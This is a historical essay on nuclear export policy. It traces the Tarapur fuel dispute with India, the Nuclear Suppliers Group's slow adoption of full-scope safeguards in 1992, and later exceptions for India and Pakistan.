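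India argued that a 1978 U.S. law could not change a 1963 agreement. It said it would keep its promises only while the United States kept supplying fuel. It also refused to put its home-built plants under safeguards unless every other country did the same, including those with nuclear weapons.

This argument was strong in international law, because a government cannot normally excuse a broken agreement by citing its own legislation. But American officials still had to obey American law, and American courts give a later statute priority over an earlier agreement. Critics in Washington also pointed to India's misuse of American heavy water in the CIRUS reactor. The heavy water was supplied under a different agreement, so its misuse did not cancel the promise about Tarapur, but it made Congress less willing to trust India's assurances about the fuel.

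### Three decisions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency with five seats, had to license each shipment. In 1978 its members split 2–2 on a shipment of 7,638 kilograms to India. Carter authorised it in a message that the American Presidency Project reproduces as *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. In March 1979 the commission approved another shipment by 3–2. John Ahearne, who voted for it, wrote that India under Prime Minister Morarji Desai was the only country to have exploded a device and then turned away from nuclear weapons.

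Two more applications, from September 1978 and August 1979, were pending. In January 1980 Indira Gandhi, who had ordered the 1974 test, returned to power and would not rule out more "peaceful" explosions. On 16 May the commission refused both licences. The formal vote was 4–0 because one supporter of the decision had missed the meeting, but Ahearne, by now the commission's chairman, called it 5–0.

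The commission said that full-scope safeguards had become compulsory on 10 March 1980. The State Department answered that both applications had met the September 1979 filing deadline and proposed shipping dates before March 1980, so they would have fallen within the grace period if officials had acted in time. The commission also cited testimony that the rule was meant to fall like a "guillotine", but State Department lawyers pointed out that an administration witness had used the word when objecting to an earlier bill, which Congress then softened.

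The department was right about the quotation, and its reading would have spared India the consequences of American delays. But the department had caused much of the delay. In August 1979 the commission had asked how changes in India's leadership affected the case, and it got no answer until 7 May 1980. The department also had a reason to prefer this reading, since it would let Carter send the fuel without making an exception that other countries could cite.

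The commission also objected that even the older conditions required reliable assurances that safeguards would continue. India had said that it would feel free of its obligations if the fuel supply stopped. Once the law made a cut-off likely, the commissioners could no longer rely on India's assurances.

### Plutonium as a hostage

Brzezinski's April *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1980) recorded that Carter had already chosen to authorise the first shipment by executive order. After the commission's vote, Brzezinski warned him that Congressman Jonathan Bingham would try to block it. Carter went ahead on 19 June, authorising both shipments in his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980). They totalled 39,718 kilograms, which newspapers reported as 38 tons. He insisted that they fell within the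 grace period and set no precedent.

Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, defended the decision before the Senate committees that day. He said that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India might reprocess what it already had, withdraw it from safeguards and ignore the American veto over other uses. Sending more fuel would preserve India's obligations for another year or two and leave time to negotiate. Christopher also wanted good relations with India after the invasion of Afghanistan, and he expected the Soviet Union to take over the supply if Washington refused.

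Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, had told the committees the day before that sending India more fuel amounted to paying a blackmailer. The spent fuel at Tarapur held more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India was threatening to use it as it liked unless more fuel came. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, pointed out that the argument for supplying fuel would get stronger with every delivery. "If we are now worried about 100 bombs' worth of plutonium," he said, the worry would double at 200.

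A rough calculation supports him. India had received about 200 tons of fuel, so it had about 5 kilograms of plutonium for each ton. At the same rate, the new shipments would eventually add 200 kilograms, or 20 bombs' worth by Gilinsky's measure. The United States would then have even more reason to fear a cut-off, and the agreement would expire in 1993 anyway.

Christopher was right about the immediate danger, but he did not explain how a delay would make India change its policy. Rowen's proposal was more practical. The United States would send new fuel only if India returned the spent fuel, and could forgive part of the Tarapur loan in exchange. Rowen thought it might not be so bad if India turned to Moscow, because the Soviet Union generally took back its customers' spent fuel.

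India also needed the fuel less urgently than it seemed from the dispute. The commission's staff thought the reactors could run for another 18 months to two years, although India's fuel factory would need the first shipment sooner. It would not need the second until about September 1981. The 1963 agreement limited India's stock to what both governments thought necessary for efficient operation, so Washington could probably have delayed the second shipment without breaking its promise.

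### Why both chambers had to object

The Act gave Congress 60 days of continuous session to stop the exports by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must pass but the president does not sign. The foreign affairs committees of both chambers recommended disapproval, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sale of A-fuel to India in congressional turndown* (1980). The House passed the resolution 298–98 on 18 September, but the Senate rejected it 48–46 on 24 September, so the fuel could be shipped.

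Under the bills that Congress first considered in 1977, either chamber could have blocked the sale alone, so the House vote would have been enough. The administration objected to several parts of those bills, and the final Act was a compromise that required both chambers to agree to block a sale and gave the president broader grounds for a waiver.

The administration had understood this advantage. Months before the vote, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* reported that a resolution might pass the House but was unlikely to pass the Senate. Even so, Carter telephoned several undecided senators from Air Force One, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* recounts, and he would have lost if two senators had changed sides.

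Carter had doubted since 1978 that Congress could constitutionally overrule him with a resolution he could not veto, but in 1980 both sides acted as though the vote would decide the matter. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of legislative veto in 1983, in a case about another law.

Supporters told the Senate that the sale would help American influence in New Delhi. Opponents said it would "eviscerate" efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Michigan Daily's *India to receive uranium* (1980). After the vote, the White House statement *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (Carter, 1980) expressed hope that talks would bring all of India's nuclear plants under safeguards. India thanked Carter but did not accept the safeguards.

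### France takes over

The law still stood in the way of later shipments. In April 1981 NZPA's *U.S. 'has cut Indian N-link'* repeated an Indian newspaper report that the Reagan administration had told India it would end the 1963 agreement. Instead, the two governments found a way to keep the agreement without American fuel. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of India's parliament, that in July 1982 Washington had proposed that France take over the supply of enriched uranium. France and India announced their agreement that November, according to ThePrint.

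Both governments had reasons to settle. The United States could obey its own law and avoid an open breach over the plutonium, while India got fuel for Tarapur without opening its other plants to inspectors. *Making A Mess*, an Indian newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, criticized India for hurrying into the deal but acknowledged that Tarapur needed fuel urgently and was running far below capacity.

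France first asked for stricter conditions and then dropped them. Another editorial, the Girilal Jain Archive's *Indo-French Ties*, doubts that France did this without other interests in mind, at a time when India was buying French military aircraft, but gives no proof of a bargain. Dropping the conditions did not require France to break the London Guidelines, because Tarapur's fuel was already under safeguards.

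In the earlier example of competing exporters, a strict seller loses the contract to a lax one. At the 1980 hearings, one senator complained that America's allies could "consistently undercut whatever rule of law we impose upon ourselves". By 1982, however, the United States needed an ally to do this at Tarapur. It arranged the ally's sale itself because it had promised the fuel and feared what the buyer would do without it.

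American refusal still hurt India, because Tarapur produced less electricity than it could have and India spent years looking for a solution. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate* reported that, before the Senate vote, Indian officials were already confident they could make a substitute fuel or buy from someone else. If they believed this, a threat to withhold fuel was unlikely to change their policy on safeguards.

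### An exception for Europe

The Act's toughest demand on Western Europe was for an American veto over the reprocessing of American fuel, which US agreements with Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, did not provide. Full-scope safeguards were less of a problem, because Euratom's members without nuclear weapons already accepted them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the rule did not apply to Britain and France.

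Congress had expected difficulties and exempted Euratom from the new conditions on reprocessing and re-export for up to two years, provided it agreed to negotiate. After that, the president could extend the exemption one year at a time. Britain and France were expanding their reprocessing industries, so Euratom had little reason to accept a new veto while the old terms continued.

Carter announced the first extension, for twelve months from 10 March 1980, in a letter to congressional leaders. He said that ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation policy, the legal test he also used for India three months later. Presidents renewed the exemption every year until the old agreement expired at the end of 1995. The new agreement, in force from 1996, gave the United States a formal right of consent but gave up most of it by accepting reprocessing in Europe in advance.

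The Act also made it easier for a president to exempt Euratom than India. Congress could stop the fuel for Tarapur with a simple majority in each house, but stopping an extension for Euratom would have required a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Euratom's members had accepted more inspection than India and had not broken a promise about peaceful use, so there were good grounds to treat them differently. But an Indian official could fairly conclude that Washington had insisted on its new rules where it expected the least resistance from its allies.

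### Lost contracts and a new standard

In 1980 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied whether the Act had caused American companies to lose export sales. Its report, *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*, found "little evidence" that the Act itself had done so, although companies and foreign customers complained about delays. Earlier American restrictions had contributed to lost reactor orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977. Customers also chose suppliers for their prices and technology, so nobody could isolate the effect of one law.

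The damage to trust is easier to see. Euratom needed an American exemption every year, and India faced a new political fight over each delivery of fuel it thought it had already secured. Congress had tied its rule to a near monopoly on enrichment that was already ending, and buyers could protect themselves because Europe now had its own plants. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (November 1980) called it "an outdated idea" to rely on American enrichment as a tool against proliferation.

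When Carter signed the Act, he predicted that other countries "will ultimately join us" (Carter 1978, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*). The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* describes how the Act directed the president to seek a worldwide export policy based on full-scope safeguards, and how American diplomats wrote the condition into revised agreements over several years. Most customers were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the condition was no great burden for them. When the filing deadline passed in September 1979, the executive branch had fuel applications pending for only three other countries that might be affected: South Africa, Argentina and Spain.

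In May 1981, GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) judged the law's short-term effect "limited" but considered it a useful long-term agenda. GAO officials told Congress the same month that more countries had joined the treaty since 1978 and that no new country had admitted to a nuclear explosion. They also reported that other suppliers had sold sensitive equipment despite American objections (GAO's *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978* (1981)). This evidence does not establish that the Act slowed proliferation. But the Act gave other governments a working example of the rule, and the largest Western supplier had already borne the political consequences of adopting it.

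The London group adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, fourteen years after Congress did. The following July, Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France would stop supplying Tarapur when the original agreement ended in October. Some Indian officials suspected a ploy to make India sign the treaty. India again refused to change its policy and eventually found other suppliers, including Russia in 2001.

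## Why did full-scope safeguards become the group's rule only in 1992?

The London suppliers held only one full meeting between September 1977 and April 1992, when they made full-scope safeguards a condition of their exports. In that time, most of them adopted the rule individually. They also learned how much a nuclear weapons programme could buy without ordering anything on the trigger list.

### Fourteen years without a meeting

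After France blocked full-scope safeguards in London, the Carter administration turned to the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), where it could pursue its main concern, reprocessing. Joseph Nye later told Stewart that the study had put off the full-scope question indefinitely. Some governments also wanted to avoid a meeting before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1980 review conference, because developing countries had come to resent export controls.

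But INFCE and the review conference were both over by the autumn of 1980, and the group still did not meet for another decade. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, attributes this to commercial interest. He was a Polish diplomat who attended meetings in the 1970s and chaired the one in 1992. According to him, governments from both East and West tried to revive the group, but some suppliers would not go beyond the conditions of 1977. In the mid-1980s an attempt even to start discussing full-scope safeguards failed. Britain had proposed the rule in London but did not apply it to its own exports in these years.

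The guidelines stayed in force, and twelve more states adopted them by 1990. But when a new kind of purchase came up, a government that wanted to stop it had to write to each competing supplier separately.

### Pakistan's inverters

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of the centrifuge company Urenco. He gave Pakistan centrifuge designs in 1974 and went home the next year to run its enrichment programme. He also knew which European companies supplied Urenco. Buying a complete enrichment plant would have triggered safeguards, so his buyers ordered parts and general-purpose machines separately.

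Inverters were among the first of these purchases to attract attention. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin-walled tube so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall, which typically moves at 300 metres a second or more. At 300 metres a second, a tube 100 millimetres across turns about 955 times a second. A simple synchronous motor turns once for each cycle of its electricity supply, so it needs about 955 hertz, but the mains supply only 50. An inverter converts mains current to the higher frequency and holds it steady. Makers of synthetic fibres also use inverters, as India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1978).

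In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls, the British arm of an American company, for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. They suspected the inverters were really for a centrifuge plant, but could find no legal power to stop the sale and did nothing. When Pakistan asked for more in 1978, the British consulted Washington. In *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, Locke (1978) reported to Nye that inverters might fall within "the spirit if not the letter" of the trigger list. He had told the British that the United States had no information about any Pakistani work on centrifuges.

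As written, the list covered only equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear work. In July 1978 the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked about inverters that a West German company, TEAM, had bought for Pakistan. The government answered that Britain now controlled equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*, 1978). This left open whether it controlled an inverter that could also run a textile mill. An Emerson shipment left Tilbury for Pakistan the following month. The government had told Allaun that the shipment had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and a minister in the next government could not explain why it had said so (Hansard, *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W*, 1979).

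### Should Britain have stopped the sale?

Emerson had a contract for 12 large inverters, worth £1.25 million, and refused to give it up. According to the summary in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), the company argued that cancellation would cost jobs and achieve little. It said Pakistan already had similar inverters and engineers trained to maintain them, and knew enough about the design to have an ordinary electronics manufacturer copy it. Another letter in the British files, *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), objected that several countries made inverters, that officials would have to investigate the end use of many harmless exports, and that a ban might only delay Pakistan.

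These objections were largely correct, but delay was still useful, and officials could approach the other manufacturers. A Foreign Office note, *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), argued that Britain had to do so, both to keep the order from going elsewhere and to protect Emerson's position. Ministers decided to require a licence and then refuse it. From 9 November 1978 the control covered any inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, whatever it was designed for. According to Allaun, a third of the order had already gone to Pakistan, and the rest was finished but still in the factory (Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979)).

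Britain first approached the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, which it believed made such inverters, and then six countries that could probably make them. It did not approach the Soviet Union, a founding member of the group, because it feared that Moscow would use the information to draw Pakistan closer.

The Americans made their own appeals to a dozen governments that November, mainly to keep Pakistan from finishing the reprocessing plant at Chashma. They sent about 300 more over the next three years, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. Swedish officials worried about how to control goods that were not on the trigger list. A West German diplomat called his country's controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought dual-use equipment there. Washington had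 to ask repeatedly before Bonn stopped inverter exports. France blocked a sale of centrifuge bellows, the flexible joints between rotor tubes, after 1,000 had gone through.

### Additions to the trigger list

In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee, which had kept meeting, rather than to the London group. British officials argued that the committee had more members and drew its authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so developing countries were less likely to attack it as a club of nuclear haves. Stewart also sees signs that Britain wanted to make Switzerland deal with the problem, since the committee's chairman was Swiss.

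The committee added centrifuge equipment in 1984 and more detail on reprocessing plants in 1985 and on gaseous diffusion in 1990. But its job was to interpret the treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared", so it could not list ordinary industrial goods. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding Export of Nuclear Material* (1984) lists inverters with the same frequency range as the British control and adds limits on stability, distortion and efficiency. It covered an inverter that met these limits only if it was specially designed or prepared to drive centrifuge motors. The entry therefore left out general-purpose inverters, whose export Britain had begun to control six years earlier. France was still outside the committee, and the London group's own list had not changed since 1978.

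### The last large suppliers change their policy

Meanwhile, more suppliers individually began to require full-scope safeguards. The dates up to 1990 come from Strulak, and those for 1991 from British records of that year's meetings, *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023) and *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023).

| Year | Suppliers that adopted the rule |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Canada |
| 1977 | Australia, Sweden |
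| 1978 | Czechoslovakia, Poland, United States |
| 1989 | Japan |
| 1990 | Germany |
| 1991 | Belgium, Britain, France, Netherlands, Switzerland |

Before the treaty's 1990 review conference, the West German diplomat Blankenstein told the British that his government would probably announce the new policy there. He expected it to have little effect, because West Germany already asked buyers for more safeguards than a particular delivery required (*Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023)).

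By then a series of scandals had made lax exports politically damaging in Bonn. In 1988 it emerged that a West German company had supplied a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya. The Christian Science Monitor's *Alleged Nuclear Exports* lists reported nuclear cases from the same decade. One company was said to have diverted 15 tons of Norwegian heavy water to India through Switzerland and Dubai, and two others to have helped Pakistan build a small research reactor. *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Krause 2005) attributes the strict export laws of 1989 and 1992 to Rabta and the role of German companies in Iraq's weapons programmes. A government under such criticism had good reason to give up a nuclear policy it could no longer easily defend, even though a full-scope rule would not have stopped smuggling or supplies to a chemical plant.

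By March 1991 France had told other governments that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards and was reconsidering its refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June it announced that it would join. Stewart gives several reasons for the change. France wanted to launch disarmament initiatives, particularly in the Middle East, but had little credibility while it stayed outside the treaty. De Gaulle's policy of independence from both blocs also made less sense after the Cold War. Once France had decided to join, it could hardly keep objecting that the rule forced the treaty's obligations on others.

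In October 1991 Germany, with Australian support, proposed writing the rule into the group's guidelines.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

The group had met again in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991, a week after the Gulf War ended. All 26 states that followed the guidelines attended and set up a working group on dual-use exports. The meeting was officially an informal one, partly to satisfy the Soviet Union, which had wanted to include large customers such as India.

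IAEA inspectors began work in Iraq in May 1991, under the terms of the ceasefire. They found that Iraq had been working on a bomb design and trying to enrich uranium with centrifuges and with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War. Much of the equipment came from companies in the supplier states. H+H Metalform, a small West German company, had sold machines that could shape centrifuge rotors. Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned company in Coventry, had exported computer-controlled machine tools under British licences. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge engineer, had sold secret drawings and was later convicted of treason.

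Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted full-scope safeguards, so it would have met the condition that the suppliers were about to adopt. International inspectors had checked the material that the government declared, but the secret programme was elsewhere. The discovery of that programme was a reason for stronger inspections, which the IAEA's members approved in 1997, and for controls on the ordinary industrial goods that Iraq had bought. That discovery gave much less direct support to a full-scope rule.

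### The Warsaw rules

The suppliers, by then 27, met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), they should not authorise exports of trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it has an agreement in force that puts all nuclear material in its "current and future peaceful nuclear activities" under safeguards. The buyer does not have to join the treaty, but it can no longer import a reactor while keeping a home-built one closed to inspectors.

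The statement allows two exceptions. A supplier may export items essential for the safe operation of an existing plant if that plant is under safeguards, and should inform the other suppliers. The policy also does not apply to existing agreements and contracts, although the suppliers stressed the importance of bringing all supplies into line with it. The statement sets no test for what is "essential" for safety and no date by which old contracts must end.

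Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants remained subject only to "restraint", even when the buyer accepted full-scope safeguards. The suppliers wrote the new rule into the guidelines at their next meeting, in Lucerne in 1993.

In Warsaw they also adopted a separate list of about 65 dual-use items. A supplier should refuse to export these items for use in a nuclear explosive or in nuclear work outside safeguards. It should also refuse if there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion" to such uses, or if the sale would undermine the aim of preventing proliferation (*Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*). Each government judges the risk itself, after considering the buyer's record and its written statement of what the goods are for.

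This test is weaker than the one for the trigger list. Under the 1992 rules, a supplier had to refuse Pakistan a new reactor because Pakistan did not accept full-scope safeguards, but it could still sell an inverter to a Pakistani textile mill if it believed the inverter would stay there. A stricter rule would have been hard to justify, since most of these goods go to factories that have no nuclear material for inspectors to count. To make undercutting harder, the members agreed to notify one another when they refused a licence. They also agreed to meet at least once a year, which might have helped with the inverters in 1978.

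### Why 1992?

Stewart considers the discovery of Iraq's programme the main reason the group met again, but the dates suggest it played a smaller role. West Germany changed its policy in 1990, and both the French change of position and the meeting in The Hague came about two months before inspectors reached Iraq. Governments were already worried by their own intelligence and export scandals, and Strulak recalls that they were moving towards agreement on dual-use controls by the end of 1990. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on those controls, also denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem, though he thought the war had brought the support needed for early agreement. That seems right for the dual-use list, but for full-scope safeguards Iraq mattered more through its effect on France.

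Strulak doubts that the Cold War had kept the group from meeting, since both sides had tried to revive the group. Stewart broadly agrees. But the rivalry did obstruct cooperation on particular cases, as when Britain decided not to warn Moscow about the inverters. The end of the Cold War removed one of France's reasons for staying outside the treaty, but it did not make every supplier stricter. Shortly before the Warsaw meeting, the Americans noticed that Russia had become reluctant to apply full-scope safeguards, which the Soviet Union had championed in 1977 (*Pages 20-21 from FCO 177-695* (2023)).

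The reactor market had also shrunk after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In the earlier sales example, an exporter that put the harm from a lax sale at 2 would undercut a strict rival for a contract worth 6. If the contract is worth only 3 and the rival stays strict, the same exporter can expect 1.5 from staying strict and 3 − 2 = 1 from undercutting, so it will stay strict. By 1991 most of its rivals had promised to stay strict. Fewer buyers objected, too, because South Africa joined the treaty that year and Argentina and Brazil signed a full-scope agreement. These changes help explain why the rule met so little resistance, but orders had been falling for a decade, so the market alone cannot explain the timing.

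The best explanation is that the rule had become less costly to adopt and politics had changed in Bonn and Paris. Most suppliers had already adopted the rule by the time they met in Warsaw. British officials valued the agreement mainly because national versions of the rule had differed and implementation had been "patchy".

Stewart argues that the group could have coordinated dual-use controls much earlier if it had kept meeting despite disagreeing about full-scope safeguards. Further meetings would at least have saved Britain from approaching eleven governments separately about one type of inverter. But every member would have had a veto over a new list, and in 1978 West Germany still thought its own controls were good enough.

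## When have suppliers made exceptions, and with what effect?

Russia used both exceptions in the 1992 rule, for existing agreements and for plant safety, to sell to India. In 1998 it revived a ten-year-old Soviet agreement to build two large power reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, and said that the agreement predated the rule. Two years later it used the safety exception.

### Russian fuel for Tarapur

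After France stopped supplying the Tarapur power station in 1993, China sold India some fuel for it. China was not yet a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the full-scope rule did not bind it. In 2000 Russia, a member, agreed to send 58 tonnes of fuel, arguing that the two old reactors would become unsafe without it.

Nearly every other member told Russia that the sale would be inconsistent with its commitments. They had the better argument, because an operator that runs out of fuel can shut the reactor down, and if ordinary fuel counts as essential for safety, the exception covers almost anything a reactor uses. Russia shipped the fuel early in 2001 anyway, and the group had no penalty to impose.

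The objections may still have had some effect. Russia later turned down an Indian request for fuel, citing the group's rules, but in 2006 it used the safety exception again. By then the United States was seeking a much larger exception.

### How India got its exemption

India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, nevertheless agreed to open civilian nuclear trade. Congress changed American law in 2006, but the United States also wanted the suppliers to change their rule, partly so that it would not be breaking a condition it had spent years promoting. India offered several commitments in return:

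- to put 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building under IAEA safeguards by 2014;
- to sign an Additional Protocol, the stronger inspection agreement that the IAEA had introduced in 1997;
- to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests;
- to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that did not have it;
- to follow the suppliers' guidelines in its own exports.

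India chose which plants to open to inspectors and kept eight power reactors, its breeder programme and its weapons plants closed. In effect, the suppliers would go back to requiring safeguards only on specific projects for one buyer, though on more projects than before.

The members met in Vienna on 21–22 August 2008 but failed to agree on an exemption for India. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were among those that objected to an exemption without conditions. The critics wanted an automatic end to trade if India conducted a nuclear test, a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and regular reviews. The United States had promised India a "clean" exemption and resisted these conditions.

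During a second meeting in early September, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated India's promises on testing and sensitive technology. His statement added little, but hesitant governments could cite it at home. American leaders also telephoned those governments. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, and the group reached consensus on 6 September.

Members could now sell listed goods to India for use in safeguarded civilian plants. Enrichment and reprocessing exports stayed subject to the guidelines' special restrictions. The holdouts had asked for a condition, but the group agreed only that all members would meet and consult if any member thought circumstances required it. After an Indian nuclear test, a single member could block a joint response by the group. Each government could still stop its own sales, and American law would generally require the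 United States to do so.

France had used the consensus rule to block full-scope safeguards for years, while Austria, Ireland and New Zealand gave up their opposition to the exception for India within a weekend. All four had the same formal veto, but France was a major exporter that the others needed in the group. The three smaller countries sold no reactors and would have faced American and Indian anger almost alone if they had blocked the exception.

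### Was the exemption worth its price?

Supporters of the exemption point out that India was never going to give up its weapons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppliers' refusals over 34 years had not opened India's home-built reactors to international inspection, but the exemption opened several. India also brought an Additional Protocol into force, aligned its export lists with the group's, and has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined the three other main export control groups, which cover missiles; conventional arms and dual-use goods; and chemical and biological materials.

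Some of this might have happened anyway. India already had good reasons not to sell bomb technology, and it passed a stricter export law in 2005, shortly before the agreement with Bush. The inspections are the clearest gain, but they are weaker than they appear. Critics consider India's Additional Protocol a diluted version of the standard text, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours stricter controls.

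The main objection to the exception for India is that it was unfair. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had opened all their nuclear plants to inspectors, and South Africa had dismantled its bombs. India got access to the same market and kept its weapons. A government deciding whether to stay in the treaty could conclude that a large enough country can refuse to sign and still eventually receive the benefits.

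Critics also feared that imported uranium would free India's own uranium for bombs. A reactor run to make weapons plutonium yields roughly 0.9 kilograms per tonne of natural uranium, so if imports freed 100 tonnes a year, India could make 90 kilograms, enough for nine bombs by the measure Victor Gilinsky used in 1980. But India would also need reactors to irradiate the uranium. Dhruva, its main source of weapons plutonium, needs only about 30 tonnes a year, and Indian mines already produced several times that. The imports would therefore matter mostly if India used its uninspected power reactors for weapons, and there is little public evidence that it has done so on a large scale. Outside estimates of India's arsenal rose from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025, while Pakistan's arsenal grew almost as much without any exemption.

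The commercial argument for the agreement has held up less well. The Bush administration told Congress that the agreement would bring reactor orders, but the Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008. Uranium exporters such as Kazakhstan and Canada have gained more.

On balance, the exemption brought India closer to the rules, though not as close as its supporters suggested. But it also weakened a principle that the suppliers had not adopted until 1992. How much it weakened that principle depends partly on what other suppliers did next.

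### China's reactors for Pakistan

China agreed to build Pakistan a power reactor at Chashma in the early 1990s. It agreed to build a second just before it joined the group in 2004. The other members accepted that its existing commitment covered both reactors, and American officials did not expect China to build any more there.

In 2010 it became clear that China would build a third and a fourth reactor in Pakistan. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had just described China's export controls as "stringent" and praised the group's work against proliferation. Chinese officials said that an agreement with Pakistan from before 2004 covered the new reactors too. They did not publish the agreement, so other governments could not check the claim. The United States replied that China needed an exemption like India's. China never asked for one, because approval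 would have required consensus and asking would have implied that the old agreement was not enough.

The open-ended exemption of 1992 for existing agreements made this defence possible. A supplier can keep selling for decades under a general promise to cooperate on nuclear power, which need never expire, whereas a contract for one reactor ends when the reactor is built. China later built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022. Its newest project is a fifth reactor at Chashma, of about 1,200 megawatts. Pakistan's regulator licensed it in December 2024, and construction began within days.

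All of these reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so they are an unlikely source of bomb material. Pakistan makes its weapons plutonium in home-built reactors at Khushab, which inspectors cannot enter. Despite the full-scope rule, Pakistan has been able to keep the Khushab reactors and still import others.

China might have made these sales without the Indian precedent, because its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan is much older. But the precedent made them harder to criticise, and Pakistani officials complained of double standards. Unlike Pakistan, India had to make commitments and persuade 45 governments to grant an open exemption, so critics at least had a chance to make demands.

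### Criteria in place of "restraint"

In the same years the suppliers tightened their rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Since 1978 the rules had required only "restraint". In early 2004, after A. Q. Khan's network was exposed for selling centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, President Bush proposed that the suppliers sell such plants only to countries that already had working ones. Several members objected that this would permanently divide the world into fuel producers and customers. Canada, for example, mined a lot of uranium and did not want to rule out enriching it one day.

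The members negotiated for seven years and in 2011 agreed on criteria that any country could in principle meet. A supplier should not authorise a sale unless the buyer:

- belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complies with it;
- is not the subject of an IAEA report of a serious safeguards breach;
- follows the suppliers' guidelines and has reported effective export controls to the UN Security Council;
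- has given the supplier assurances on peaceful use, lasting safeguards and re-export;
- has committed itself to agreed standards of security and safety.

The buyer must also have full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. Brazil and Argentina, which had not accepted the protocol, would not agree to the requirement without an alternative. The text therefore allows a buyer, "pending this", to apply "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional system of accounting such as the one the two countries share.

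For enrichment, suppliers should also avoid sharing the technology to design and make the machines, and should try to sell plants only on terms that keep the buyer from copying them. Engineers call such a plant a "black box". These new terms go further than the 1978 guidelines, which only put copies under safeguards. European centrifuge makers had already supplied plants in France and the United States on such terms, showing that they were commercially workable.

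The old wording on restraint remains, so meeting every criterion still does not entitle a buyer to a plant. India protested because the first criterion excluded it from these sales less than three years after its "clean" exemption. But the exemption had left such exports subject to the guidelines, which the suppliers were free to tighten.

### India outside the door

India could buy under the group's rules after 2008 but had no part in making them. The United States endorsed India's membership in 2010. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later.

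New members need unanimous approval. The group considers whether an applicant can supply nuclear goods, controls its exports and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent treaty. It weighs these factors but does not strictly require them, so India's supporters argue that its record can make up for its absence from the treaty. China replies that the group should first agree on one standard for every country outside the treaty, which in practice ties India's application to Pakistan's. Friendship with Pakistan is not the only reason to link the two, because India, once admitted, could permanently block Pakistan's entry.

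The members reached no decision on admitting India or Pakistan at their plenary in Seoul in June 2016, and they have not reached one since. China is the most visible obstacle. By 2024 several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region also did not want to admit either country yet, although some had publicly supported India in principle. Their doubts about India came partly from working with it in the other export control groups.

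India has little reason to offer more. It already has the exemption, and membership would mainly add status and a veto over future rules. The suppliers gave up their strongest inducement when they granted the exemption in 2008, so they can't use access to the market to persuade India to open more plants to inspection or sign the treaty banning nuclear tests.

### The group during the war in Ukraine

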